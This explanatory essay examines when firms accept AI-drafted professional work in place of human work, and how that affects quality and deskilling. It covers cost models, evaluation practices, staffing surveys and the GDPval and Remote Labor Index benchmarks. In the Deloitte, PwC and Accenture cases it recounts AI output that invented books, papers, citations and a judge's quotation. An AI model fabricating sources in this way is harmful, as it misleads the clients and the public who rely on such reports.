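# "Good Enough" AI Output and the Quality and Skills of Professional Work

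## What "good enough", quality and deskilling mean

Generative AI systems can draft consultants' reports, legal memos, translations, software and financial models, which firms used to buy from people with years of training. A manager who uses such a draft has decided that it is good enough. The draft is often cheaper and quicker than a professional's work, but using it raises the worries that quality will fall and that professionals will lose their skills or never develop them. Neither is inevitable, since AI output can be better than a professional's and some technologies have made jobs more skilled.

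In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on welfare that it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about US$290,000. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found that the report credited a law professor there with a nonexistent book outside her field. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal court judge. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that a generative AI system had helped to produce the report.

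Somebody at Deloitte judged that text fit to send. The acceptance threshold is the lowest quality at which a manager will use AI output in place of a professional's work. Verification is the checking needed to know whether output is right, and it takes work. Here, someone would have had to look up every reference. The invented book was a hidden error, a fault that the manager or buyer cannot see when accepting the work. The detection lag is the time between a fall in quality and when buyers notice and react. In this case it was a little under two months, since the Australian press first reported the errors in late August.

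Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a second Deloitte case, in Canada, and other firms have had the same trouble. According to Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, PwC was the last of the four largest accounting firms to have such an embarrassment, though its faulty reports were marketing material, not client work. Accenture was accused in November 2026 of publishing research with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies, as Cawley (2026) reports in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. All of these documents are public, so anyone can check their footnotes. These cases don't show how often such faults occur, especially in work that stays in a client's files.

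### Substitution and assistance

Substitution means that the AI produces the work and a person at most reviews it. Assistance means that a person does the work with the AI's help. A bank analyst who builds a valuation model and then asks an AI system to look for mistakes in it is using the system for assistance. If the analyst's boss asks the system for the whole model, skims it and sends it to the client, that is substitution. Crowston and Bolici make much the same distinction in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, where they write that people use AI results "either in support of or as a substitute for" their own direct involvement.

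Someone who did the work knows which figures were guesses and where the sources disagreed, while a reviewer has only the finished page.

Assistance and substitution are easy to confuse. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals did a writing task, some of them with ChatGPT. According to Crowston and Bolici's 2025 review, *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, most of the ChatGPT users seem to have handed in its text with little or no editing. That makes their use of ChatGPT more or less substitution, even though it could pass for assistance.

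Deloitte's case is unclear too. According to an AI-generated summary on the page of NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*, the firm said that it used AI only in early drafts and that experts reviewed the final text. If that is right, the experts approved a report citing a book that Rudge immediately recognised as fake.

### What a buyer can see

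Quality is how well a piece of work serves the need for which the client bought it. The client can see some of it on delivery, such as fluent prose, the right format and a met deadline. Accuracy, sound judgement and fit to this client's case rather than the typical one are mostly hidden. With human authors, the visible qualities were some evidence of the hidden ones. A person who could write 200 fluent pages on welfare law had probably read a good deal of it, and a footnote suggested that somebody had opened the source. A language model can produce fluent pages and footnotes when nobody has read the law or opened the source. One of the PwC footnotes that Constantin describes cited a survey result with a link to a news article that never mentioned the survey.

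Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after receiving them. A later paper, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods*, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Repairs, medical treatment and legal advice are the usual examples of credence goods. A professional document can belong to all three classes. A law firm's client sees a contract's layout immediately, finds out in use whether the other side will sign it, and may never learn whether a different clause would have served better.

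Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use car repair to illustrate the problem. After a repair, the customer can observe only whether the car runs. If it doesn't, the garage did less than the fault required, which they call undertreatment. If it does, the garage may still have done a bigger repair than the car needed (overtreatment) or billed for a bigger repair than it did (overcharging), and the customer cannot tell.

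AI drafts fit this scheme well. A firm that charges consultants' rates for AI-written text has undertreated the client if the problem needed a consultant, and has only overcharged if the text was all the problem needed. The client may be unable to tell which has happened, because a bad report does not fail as obviously as a bad car repair.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can still keep experts honest if customers are alike and going to another expert after the diagnosis would cost too much to be worthwhile. The customer must also be able to verify what kind of service the expert provided, or the expert must be liable for inadequate service. Disclosing AI use would be a step towards verification, and a refund would be a step towards liability. In the Australian case, the disclosure and the refund came only after an outsider had complained.

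How much of a work's quality is hidden also depends on the expertise of the person judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. Rudge recognized that the book was invented because he knew the field and had never heard of the book. An official without that background would have had to check whether it existed.

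Even Rudge's discovery covered only errors that were easy to check. Willison (2025), in *6th October 2025*, quotes the note Deloitte added to the corrected report. The firm had fixed citations and amended its summary of a court case, and it stated that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Anyone can look up a citation, but whether the recommendations were right for Australia's welfare system is a credence quality, and the public has little more than Deloitte's word for it.

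### Three forms of deskilling

Deskilling is a loss of skill in a worker or an occupation. It can happen when workers stop using a skill or never learn it, or when employers redesign jobs to need less skill.

People who once had a skill can lose it through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes how each decision to hand a task to the AI may be reasonable even though together they wear the skill away. Detecting this loss requires measuring how well people do the task without the AI, which few workplaces have a reason to do until the tool disappears. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accountants had relied on highly automated software for so long that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. The problem surfaced when the company switched to a less automated package.

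Beginners can fail to learn skills in the first place. Much professional knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down and people pick it up by working beside experts. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that juniors lose the work that forms this judgement when AI generates the ideas and drafts the communications, and that the gap stays hidden until a really new problem arrives. A recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described putting job descriptions into an AI system and asking candidates the questions it produced: "I'm just reading from a prompter". This kind of loss is harder to spot than skills fading from disuse, because beginners, unlike experienced doctors, have no earlier assessments to compare their performance with.

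In the third form of deskilling, the job itself changes, regardless of who holds it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) traces this change among freelancers, first in translation, where clients now pay people to correct machine output, and more recently in software. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work, so a redesigned job can also lead to the other two forms: less practice of the skills they have and fewer chances to learn the skills they lack. This argument is based on two trades and does not rest on any measurement of people's ability.

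Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" even more broadly. They include cases where a system helps novices more than experts, an effect known as levelling, because the job then demands less skill. In one of their examples, an experiment by Campero and colleagues, 50 people who were not programmers recreated a web page with the help of a language model, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professional programmers. The task needed less skill than before, but no programmer in the experiment forgot how to code, and the novices could do something new. Levelling shows that output depends less on skill, but it doesn't show whether anyone's skill has declined.

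### Braverman's thesis and the upskilling reply

The idea that employers strip skill out of jobs is much older than AI. The Marxist writer Harry Braverman made the best-known case for it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that managers divide work to make labour cheap and to take control of it. He starts with a tinsmith who makes funnels. To fill a large order, the tinsmith cuts out all the pieces, then rolls them all, then solders them all. This saves time, and the tinsmith can still make a whole funnel. An employer goes further and gives each operation to a different worker, so that none of the workers can make a whole funnel.

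Braverman found the reason for the further step in the work of the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who wrote about manufacturing in 1832. A craftsman who does the whole job must have enough skill for its hardest part, so the employer pays at least the wage for that skill for every hour, even the hours spent on the easiest part. If the job is divided, the employer pays each worker the rate for their own operation and buys expensive skill only for the hours that need it. In Braverman's words, "dividing the craft cheapens its individual parts". In the pin trade that Babbage studied, using only craftsmen at the top rate would have more than doubled the labour bill, even if they worked just as fast.

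When an AI system drafts for almost nothing, someone still has to check the draft, and checking may be the hardest part of the job. If so, Babbage's principle would assign it to an expert. A manager who has someone junior skim the draft is saving money on work that still calls for an expert's wage.

The reply to Braverman is that technology also creates skilled tasks. Crowston and Bolici cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of a paper mill where operators had each controlled a single function. After automation, they controlled more of the process and took over some of the managers' work. Crowston and Bolici also cite a 1984 review by Attewell and Rule, who found both deskilling and upgrading and could not easily say which predominated.

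Braverman had anticipated part of this, and criticised the official statistics that showed American workers becoming more skilled. The census ranked machine operatives as "semi-skilled", yet in a study of a large car company 65% of the workforce had learned their jobs in under a month. Years of schooling had also risen, but he attributed much of this to causes other than the demands of the job, such as laws meant to keep young people out of a crowded labour market. These are good objections to measuring skill by job titles and diplomas, but they don't apply to the evidence from the paper mill, which was based on what the operators actually did.

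Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, distinguish the two outcomes by which tasks are automated. Automating the simple tasks leaves work that needs more expertise, while automating the hard ones lets less expert people enter the occupation and lowers wages. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, which covers more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018, gives taxi drivers as an example. Satellite navigation automated their knowledge of the streets, and there are now many more drivers on lower wages. When simpler tasks disappeared, jobs became more specialised and often better paid, though there were fewer of them. The data end before generative AI, and neither wages nor expertise directly measures the quality of the work.

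Studies of AI itself have mixed results, but more of them support Braverman. In Crowston and Bolici's table of results, six of the eleven entries show deskilling in their broad sense, four show experience keeping its value, and one shows upskilling. The upskilling entry is a telephone sales experiment in which an AI system handled the whole first stage, finding out which customers were interested. Agents then spent their time on the harder conversations, and the best of them were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the worst. Fully substituting AI for people on the first task thus raised the skill needed for the next.

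### The chain of claims

The case against "good enough" AI work is a series of claims, and any of them can turn out false.

1. Managers accept work that is worse than a professional's. This is false wherever the AI is as good or better. An investment bank's chief executive told the author of an October 2026 opinion piece, Adams (2026), in *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, that AI tools now do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately. That is one executive's view at second hand. But in Noy and Zhang's experiment, too, the people with ChatGPT produced better writing, and they had a 2023 model.
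2. Checking misses the faults. It need not, if reviewers can find the errors at a price the firm is willing to pay.
3. The quality that reaches the buyer falls. A firm could instead spend what it saves on drafting on better review. Firms may not know which has happened: Paoli notes that in June 2025 Britain's accounting regulator warned the largest firms that they were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.
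4. Skills fall, in one or more of the three forms. Workers might keep practising, or move to harder tasks as the sales agents did.
5. The firm or society pays later. If the AI goes on doing the task reliably, nobody may miss the lost skill. And the bill may go to someone else, because part of the benefit of training a worker goes to other firms and later generations, a training externality.

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is a reason to test them separately.

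Deskilling can also happen when the quality of work does not fall. The better the AI, the less reason a manager has to give the task to a person, and the less practice anyone gets. Adams accepts that the bank's tools are good but still objects, because analysts' work is how banks train their future leaders. Toulon, in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not*, reports a similar concern from the hedge fund trade body AIMA that if AI takes over junior analysis, firms may need another way to give future portfolio managers the experience from which investment judgement has traditionally come.

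## How managers decide that AI output is acceptable

A manager may be right to use an AI report they know is worse than a professional's if it is cheap enough that the firm saves money even after paying for the extra mistakes. To find out, the manager has to compare the total cost of each report. The AI report's total is the cost of producing and checking it plus the expected loss from errors the check misses. The professional's total is the fee or salary plus the expected loss from the professional's errors. An expected loss is the chance of a serious error multiplied by what the error costs the firm.

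### The acceptance rule

Suppose that a professional's report costs $1,000 and has a serious error 2% of the time. An AI report costs $170, including a person's review, and has one 6% of the time. If a serious error costs the firm L dollars, the AI report is cheaper when

170 + 0.06L < 1,000 + 0.02L

which is true as long as L is below $20,750. Over a hundred reports the firm saves $83,000 and gets four more serious errors, so it can afford to lose up to $20,750 on each. An AI that made no more errors than the professional would be the cheaper choice whatever an error cost.

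By the same inequality, the firm can accept an error rate of up to 2% plus 830/L, where L is the cost of an error in dollars. If an error costs $10,000, the firm should accept AI reports that are wrong up to 10.3% of the time. If an error costs $50,000, the limit is about 3.7%, and making the AI and its review free would raise it only to 4%. When errors are expensive, making the AI more accurate matters much more than making it cheaper.

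Whether review saves money also depends on how much a serious error costs the firm. Suppose the $170 consists of $20 for the draft and $150 for the reviewer, and that 10% of the reports would have a serious error without review. Reviewing a hundred reports then costs $15,000 and prevents four of these errors, or $3,750 per error prevented. A firm that loses less than that on an error saves money by sending out the draft without review.

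So far L has been the firm's loss, but the client may lose much more. Suppose that an error costs the client $50,000 and the firm has to make good only $10,000 of it. The firm's expected cost is $770 for the AI report ($170 plus 6% of $10,000) and $1,200 for the professional's, so it chooses the AI. Together, the firm and client can expect to bear $3,170 with the AI report and $2,000 with the professional's. Choosing the AI saves the firm $430 but costs the client $1,600, so no discount could leave both better off. A client who understood this would refuse the AI report, but one who can't judge the report has no reason to. The liability in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model matters here because a firm that had to pay the full $50,000 would choose the professional.

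### A published adoption threshold

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) work out a similar rule for a whole firm and ask how much knowledge the firm should then pay for. In their model, a firm has workers and experts, like a law firm's attorneys and partners. Problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Workers solve the problems they can and take the rest to an expert, who can solve any problem but costs more. The worked case below uses the values behind one of the paper's figures, plus an AI that covers half the problems and gets a fifth of those wrong.

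| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| x | a worker's knowledge, as the share of problems they can solve alone | the firm chooses |
| w | pay for a unit of working time, whoever works it | 0.25 |
| k | premium for knowledge; a person with knowledge x earns w + ½kx² | 0.8 |
| t_c | expert time taken up by one question from a worker | 0.8 |
| r | the AI's capability, as the share of problems it covers | 0.5 |
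| h | share of the AI's answers that are wrong | 0.2 |
| t_v | time to check one AI answer | 0.5 |
| t_r | time to redo a wrong one | 0.8 |

A unit of time is what a worker needs for one problem, and solving a problem earns the firm 1.

Without AI, the firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be. A slightly more knowledgeable worker costs more, at a rate of kx, but asks fewer questions, which saves expert time worth (w + ½k) × t_c. The firm does best when the added cost equals the saving. Here 0.8x = 0.65 × 0.8, so x is 0.65, and workers solve 65% of problems alone.

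Now the AI takes over the easiest half of the problems. This is substitution because workers check every answer and redo the wrong ones. An AI-solved problem takes up t_v + h × t_r of a worker's time, or 0.66 units instead of 1. The firm should adopt the AI as long as that sum is below 1, so the error rate h must be below (1 − t_v)/t_r. With these values the threshold is 62.5%, so the AI could be worth adopting even if more than half of its answers were wrong.

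The threshold is so high because Xu and colleagues assume that checking catches every error. Under that assumption, nothing faulty reaches the client, and the only loss from a wrong answer is the time spent redoing it. The threshold therefore shows when AI saves labour, but is of little use for judging quality. In the report example, by contrast, the 6% are errors that survive review.

Checking also requires knowledge. Xu and colleagues assume that workers can check an answer only if they could have solved the problem themselves, so the firm can't hire anyone who knows less than the AI. If the AI in the worked case covered 90% of the problems, the firm would need workers who could solve 90% of them instead of 65%, and their higher pay would lower the adoption threshold from 62.5% to about 56%.

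Whether the firm then requires more or less knowledge from its workers depends on how it uses the AI. It requires more when the AI substitutes at the worker level. In the worked example, the firm needs only 0.83 workers for every one it needed before, so it pays the knowledge premium on fewer people, while each question to an expert costs as much as before. The best level of worker knowledge, x, therefore rises from 0.65 to 0.78.

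When AI assists workers, the firm requires less knowledge from them. Workers still do every problem, but the AI helps them with half of those they can't solve alone. An expert checks these answers and helps to correct the wrong ones, which takes 0.66 units of expert time per problem instead of 0.8. Averaged over all the problems that workers can't solve alone, expert time falls from 0.8 to 0.73 units. Because gaps in workers' knowledge now take up less expert time, x falls to 0.59. The adoption threshold is also stricter, since h must be below 1 − t_v/t_c, or 37.5%.

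Workers also need to know less if the firm uses AI to answer their questions in place of experts, or to help the experts answer faster, because either use makes help cheaper for the firm.

A firm that has AI do the drafting and then hires cheaper people to check it is therefore doing the opposite of what this model implies it should. It may still be following the acceptance rule if clients bear most of the harm from errors, a possibility Xu and colleagues leave out. They expect their results to hold best where answers are clearly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive, as in software, law and financial analysis. The model also leaves out learning, so "more knowledge" means only that the firm hires people who already know more.

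### How firms set the bar

To apply the acceptance rule, a manager needs the AI's error rate, the professional's error rate and the cost of an error. Studies of firms that build AI systems suggest that at least one of these is often missing.

The largest of these studies is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in use or in pilots. Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Asked why they had built the agent, 80% of the practitioners named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named lower risk. The interviewed teams usually measured productivity by how long a task took from start to finish. This is easy to time and makes the agents look very good, since even those that need several minutes are often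 ten times faster than a person.

Only 39% had compared their agent with the existing software or with people doing the same work, and 26% said that there was no meaningful baseline. Some had good reasons, such as a team whose human resources agent replaced a mixture of staff procedures and old software, with no single part they could isolate for comparison. But a firm that has never measured its professionals' error rate can't judge whether a 6% error rate is bad.

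Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and side-by-side trials of two versions. Teams that used a second AI model to grade the answers combined it with human review. Two of these teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. In this scheme, only the random sample can reveal errors the grader was confident about.

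A small pilot can mislead managers. If 6% of AI reports have a serious error, a pilot of 20 reports will contain none 29% of the time. To rule out a 6% error rate with 95% confidence, a firm would need 49 reports in a row without a serious error, and a professional with a 2% error rate would pass that test only 37% of the time. These figures assume that whoever checks the reports finds every serious error.

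Researchers who review medical and other literature can use a stricter procedure. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends that reviewers decide how much relevant evidence they are willing to lose, then test the AI on a random sample of the abstracts in their review. If the AI loses more than that, people do the screening. This limit is an acceptance threshold in the full sense because the reviewers set it before they see the result and know what will happen if the AI fails.

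*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in early 2025 with 19 people who build products on top of existing language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system out and seeing whether the answers felt right. Thirteen struggled to define good output, and one wasn't sure whether a score of 40% was good or bad. Benchmarks didn't help much because a general test is a poor measure of a particular product. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble using their results to make improvements. One had asked whether the company would withdraw its product if the scores were bad, and reported that "no one answers". Another described colleagues who heard about a problem late in development and released the product anyway.

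Van der Maden and colleagues defend the vibe checks, arguing that an experienced person's impression can capture things that no metric does, and that teams should make such checks more systematic instead of replacing them. One participant, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters, read the lines aloud and gave each a mark in a spreadsheet. That seems a sensible way to judge dialogue, but it would be a poor way to find an invented court case, which feels just as right as a real one. As another participant said, "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake".

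Some organisations let users decide whether AI output is acceptable. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model built into a hospital's electronic health records. The researchers followed it for four and a half months and tried to predict which answers clinicians would reject. Acceptance is worth measuring because clinicians abandon tools they don't find useful. But a clinician's approval shows only that the answer looked right to someone busy, so an answer with an error the clinician missed counts as a success.

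These studies mostly describe people who build AI systems. Managers deciding whether to accept a particular report are harder to observe. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest account, based on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Drafting was rarely the hard part for these workers, who put their effort into what the researchers call "release work", making a draft defensible before a client saw it. They checked drafts against the standards of their field, found real sources when the AI's references failed, and did some tasks without AI. The interviews are from 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, but the incentives haven't changed. In a small business, the person who uses the AI often also answers to the client, and so loses more when the work is bad than an employee deep inside a large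 firm.

### Costs that the measures leave out

Time saved, user approval and a quick payback are all easy to measure, and each leaves out part of the AI's total cost.

Managers can easily undercount checking time because the people who check often work in another department or are too senior to record their hours by task. In the report example, suppose that the reviewer is a partner whose time costs $200 an hour and who spends three hours on each report. With $20 for the draft, the AI report then costs $620 instead of $170, and it remains cheaper than the professional's only if an error costs the firm less than $9,500. A manager who looks only at the drafting budget will see a saving of $980 a report and won't notice that the limit on the cost of an error has fallen by more than half. Workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work, causes the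 same problem because it saves the sender time but adds to the recipient's, which comes out of someone else's budget.

Losses from errors also show up late. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatments. The team learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. Programmers can often spot a fault within minutes because the code doesn't run or fails its tests. According to Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026*, nearly half of decision-makers expect AI spending to pay for itself within a year, and only 14% commit to three years. If errors take two years to come to light, a manager with a one-year deadline counts none of them, so the AI report looks $830 cheaper no matter how often it is wrong.

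Adding up expected losses also doesn't show whether errors happen together. A hundred professionals will mostly make different mistakes, but one AI system that misapplies a tax rule can repeat the error in every report that involves the rule, and all the affected clients may complain at once. A firm that could handle six separate complaints a year may not survive sixty in one week, even if that happens only once a decade and the average loss is the same.

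Managers' assessments also omit some effects on staff. When juniors no longer write reports, they lose practice, and no pilot lasts long enough to measure that loss. Research described in Fortune (2026) also links layoffs to worse attitudes to AI among employees, which in turn predict smaller productivity gains.

Cost per report also leaves out benefits of using AI, some of which are as hard to measure as the errors. A client may get an answer the same day, for example, or commission a report that nobody would have commissioned at $1,000.

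### Deciding before the results are in

Many firms have made staffing decisions before they could have known the result of any such comparison. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, who studies analytics at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) reports that only 2% of organisations had made large cuts in headcount because of AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had cut headcount in anticipation, which is where the "thirty times" comes from.

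The ratio probably overstates the gap. The 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% seems to include cuts of any size, and the underlying report refers to "actual or planned" reductions. The survey's sponsor also sells training in organising AI projects, and the two researchers run an advisory firm that helps companies measure the value of AI. Still, the gap is so large that a fairer comparison would probably not reverse it.

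The same survey shows that many firms knew little about the value they were getting from AI. Of the executives asked, 44% said that generative AI was the hardest kind of AI to measure returns on, and Srinivasan's *The six-stage journey* reports that 47% lacked a repeatable way to put a value on AI projects. According to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*, only 4% of firms with unmeasured pilots claimed a "great deal" of value from AI, compared with 44% of those that measured results after introducing AI and 85% of those that formally reported them. The researchers conclude that measurement is what separates the successful firms from the rest. The causation may partly run the other way, because a firm with good results has more to report.

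A survey of 734 senior financial executives in the United States gives a much calmer picture. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The respondents came from 48 states and every major industry except farming and government, and most belong to a regular panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), the panel members answered between 11 November and 16 December 2025, and the researchers added a smaller group from professional associations and Duke alumni over the following weeks.

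The executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). Large firms expected cuts, while small firms expected slight growth. Half of the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles at their company, 6% were unsure, and 44% named something it would replace. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reported the 44% as the share of finance chiefs who plan AI-related job cuts, but the question was about roles and responsibilities, and a company can automate a responsibility without dismissing anyone.

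Baslandze and colleagues also counted how often the executives described AI as replacing work in an occupation and how often as enhancing it. Office and administrative support had about two mentions of replacement for each of enhancement. The ratio was 0.83 for business and financial occupations, including accountants and analysts, and 0.47 for legal ones. These counts reflect the intentions of finance departments. They suggest that at the end of 2025 most firms saw AI as assistance in law but were nearly evenly divided about its role in accounting and analysis.

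Sixty percent of firms can be cutting staff while fewer than one job in 200 disappears, because one survey counts firms and the other counts jobs. A company with 10,000 employees that leaves 20 posts empty is among the 60% but has shrunk by only 0.2%. The surveys also cover different countries and firms of different sizes.

The finance chiefs may also have overestimated their gains so far. Baslandze and colleagues subtracted the AI-related change in employment from the AI-related change in revenue and got a productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025, but the executives gave higher figures when asked directly about output per worker. The researchers think the extra revenue will probably come later, because the gains reported for 2025 are close to those implied by the executives' forecasts for 2026. That is plausible, but both figures come from the same people, who may be optimistic about both years.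 The gap between the calculated and reported gains would also appear if AI saved time on drafts and someone else spent that time correcting them.

Expected improvement in the models is by itself a reason to wait, but it can still make acting before the results are in rational if switching later would be harder. Suppose a serious error costs the firm $30,000. At today's 6% error rate, the AI report costs $1,970 in total, $370 more than the professional's $1,600. If next year's model makes serious errors only 3% of the time, the AI report will cost $1,070, $530 less than the professional's. A firm with 1,000 reports a year that switches now loses $370,000, and gains nothing by it if it could switch just as easily next year.

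Starting early pays when switching to AI takes time. The firm might use AI for 50 reports this year, at an extra cost of $18,500, and learn how to review them and where they go wrong. If that lets it switch three months sooner, it gains $132,500. A trial is enough to get this advantage, so professionals can still write the other 950 reports.

Unlike buying a report, hiring commits a firm for years. If a graduate needs three years to become useful, the firm should compare the graduate with the AI it expects to have in three years. Davenport and Srinivasan's advice to base no workforce decisions on unproven AI is therefore too strict for hiring, but it is better advice about layoffs. A firm that skips one year's intake can recruit again the next year, although it will have a gap in its ranks, whereas experienced people it dismisses may go to a competitor. The same forecast can justify a smaller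 intake and still be far too uncertain to justify dismissing the people who know how to check the AI's work. It is also unclear whether the cuts bring in money, as Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* that the research firm Gartner found no correlation between workforce reductions and higher returns.

Managers' forecasts have a mixed record so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), reported headcount reductions over the past year were much smaller than respondents had expected. A better model also doesn't always improve the work immediately. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study found that a new model broke an agent they had carefully adjusted to the old one, and they had to keep both models running.

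## How AI output is tested against professional work

Applying the acceptance rule requires knowing the error rates of both the AI and the professional, and many firms have measured neither. Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, can provide some of this information. Two of them, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, compare AI output with professionals' work. In February 2026, the best AI output was at least as good as the professional's 74% of the time on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

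### GDPval

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. One task, summarised by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment maker's customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up international standards online.

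The AI model receives the same request and files and produces its own deliverable. An expert from the same occupation then ranks the deliverables without being told which is the AI's. For the launch results, each model attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The score used here is the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied.

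Experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. They could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the model Grok's output occasionally included its name.

At launch in 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

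A GDPval score partly reflects qualities that any buyer can see on delivery. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the appearance of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of its formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that dealt mostly with layout and formatting checks, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would welcome the neater slides, but the higher win rate is not evidence that the figures on them were more often correct.

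GDPval-AA is a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It uses GDPval's public tasks but leaves out the human deliverables, so it compares models only with one another and doesn't show whether any of them matches a professional. An AI model judges the work; in February 2026 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, compared with a fixed 1600 for one of DeepSeek's models. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge should prefer Claude's work to the DeepSeek model's about 82% of the time.

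### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had done for paying clients on the online marketplace Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, while the averages were $633 and 29 hours. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours.

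The AI gets the client's brief and input files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly every project fails. Two people who each rejected a random 95% of projects would agree about 90% of the time.

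At launch, the best AI agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Many failures were obvious, such as videos that stopped early, missing or corrupt files, and drawings that looked like a child's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that the earlier figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

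The score has since more than doubled. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's November comparisons, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Better test conditions account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that in the first tests, models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. The budget per project had risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even though it already had much more time and software than the first models, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models and the critic.

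### Why the scores differ

The gap between the benchmarks remains when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a very high effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort.

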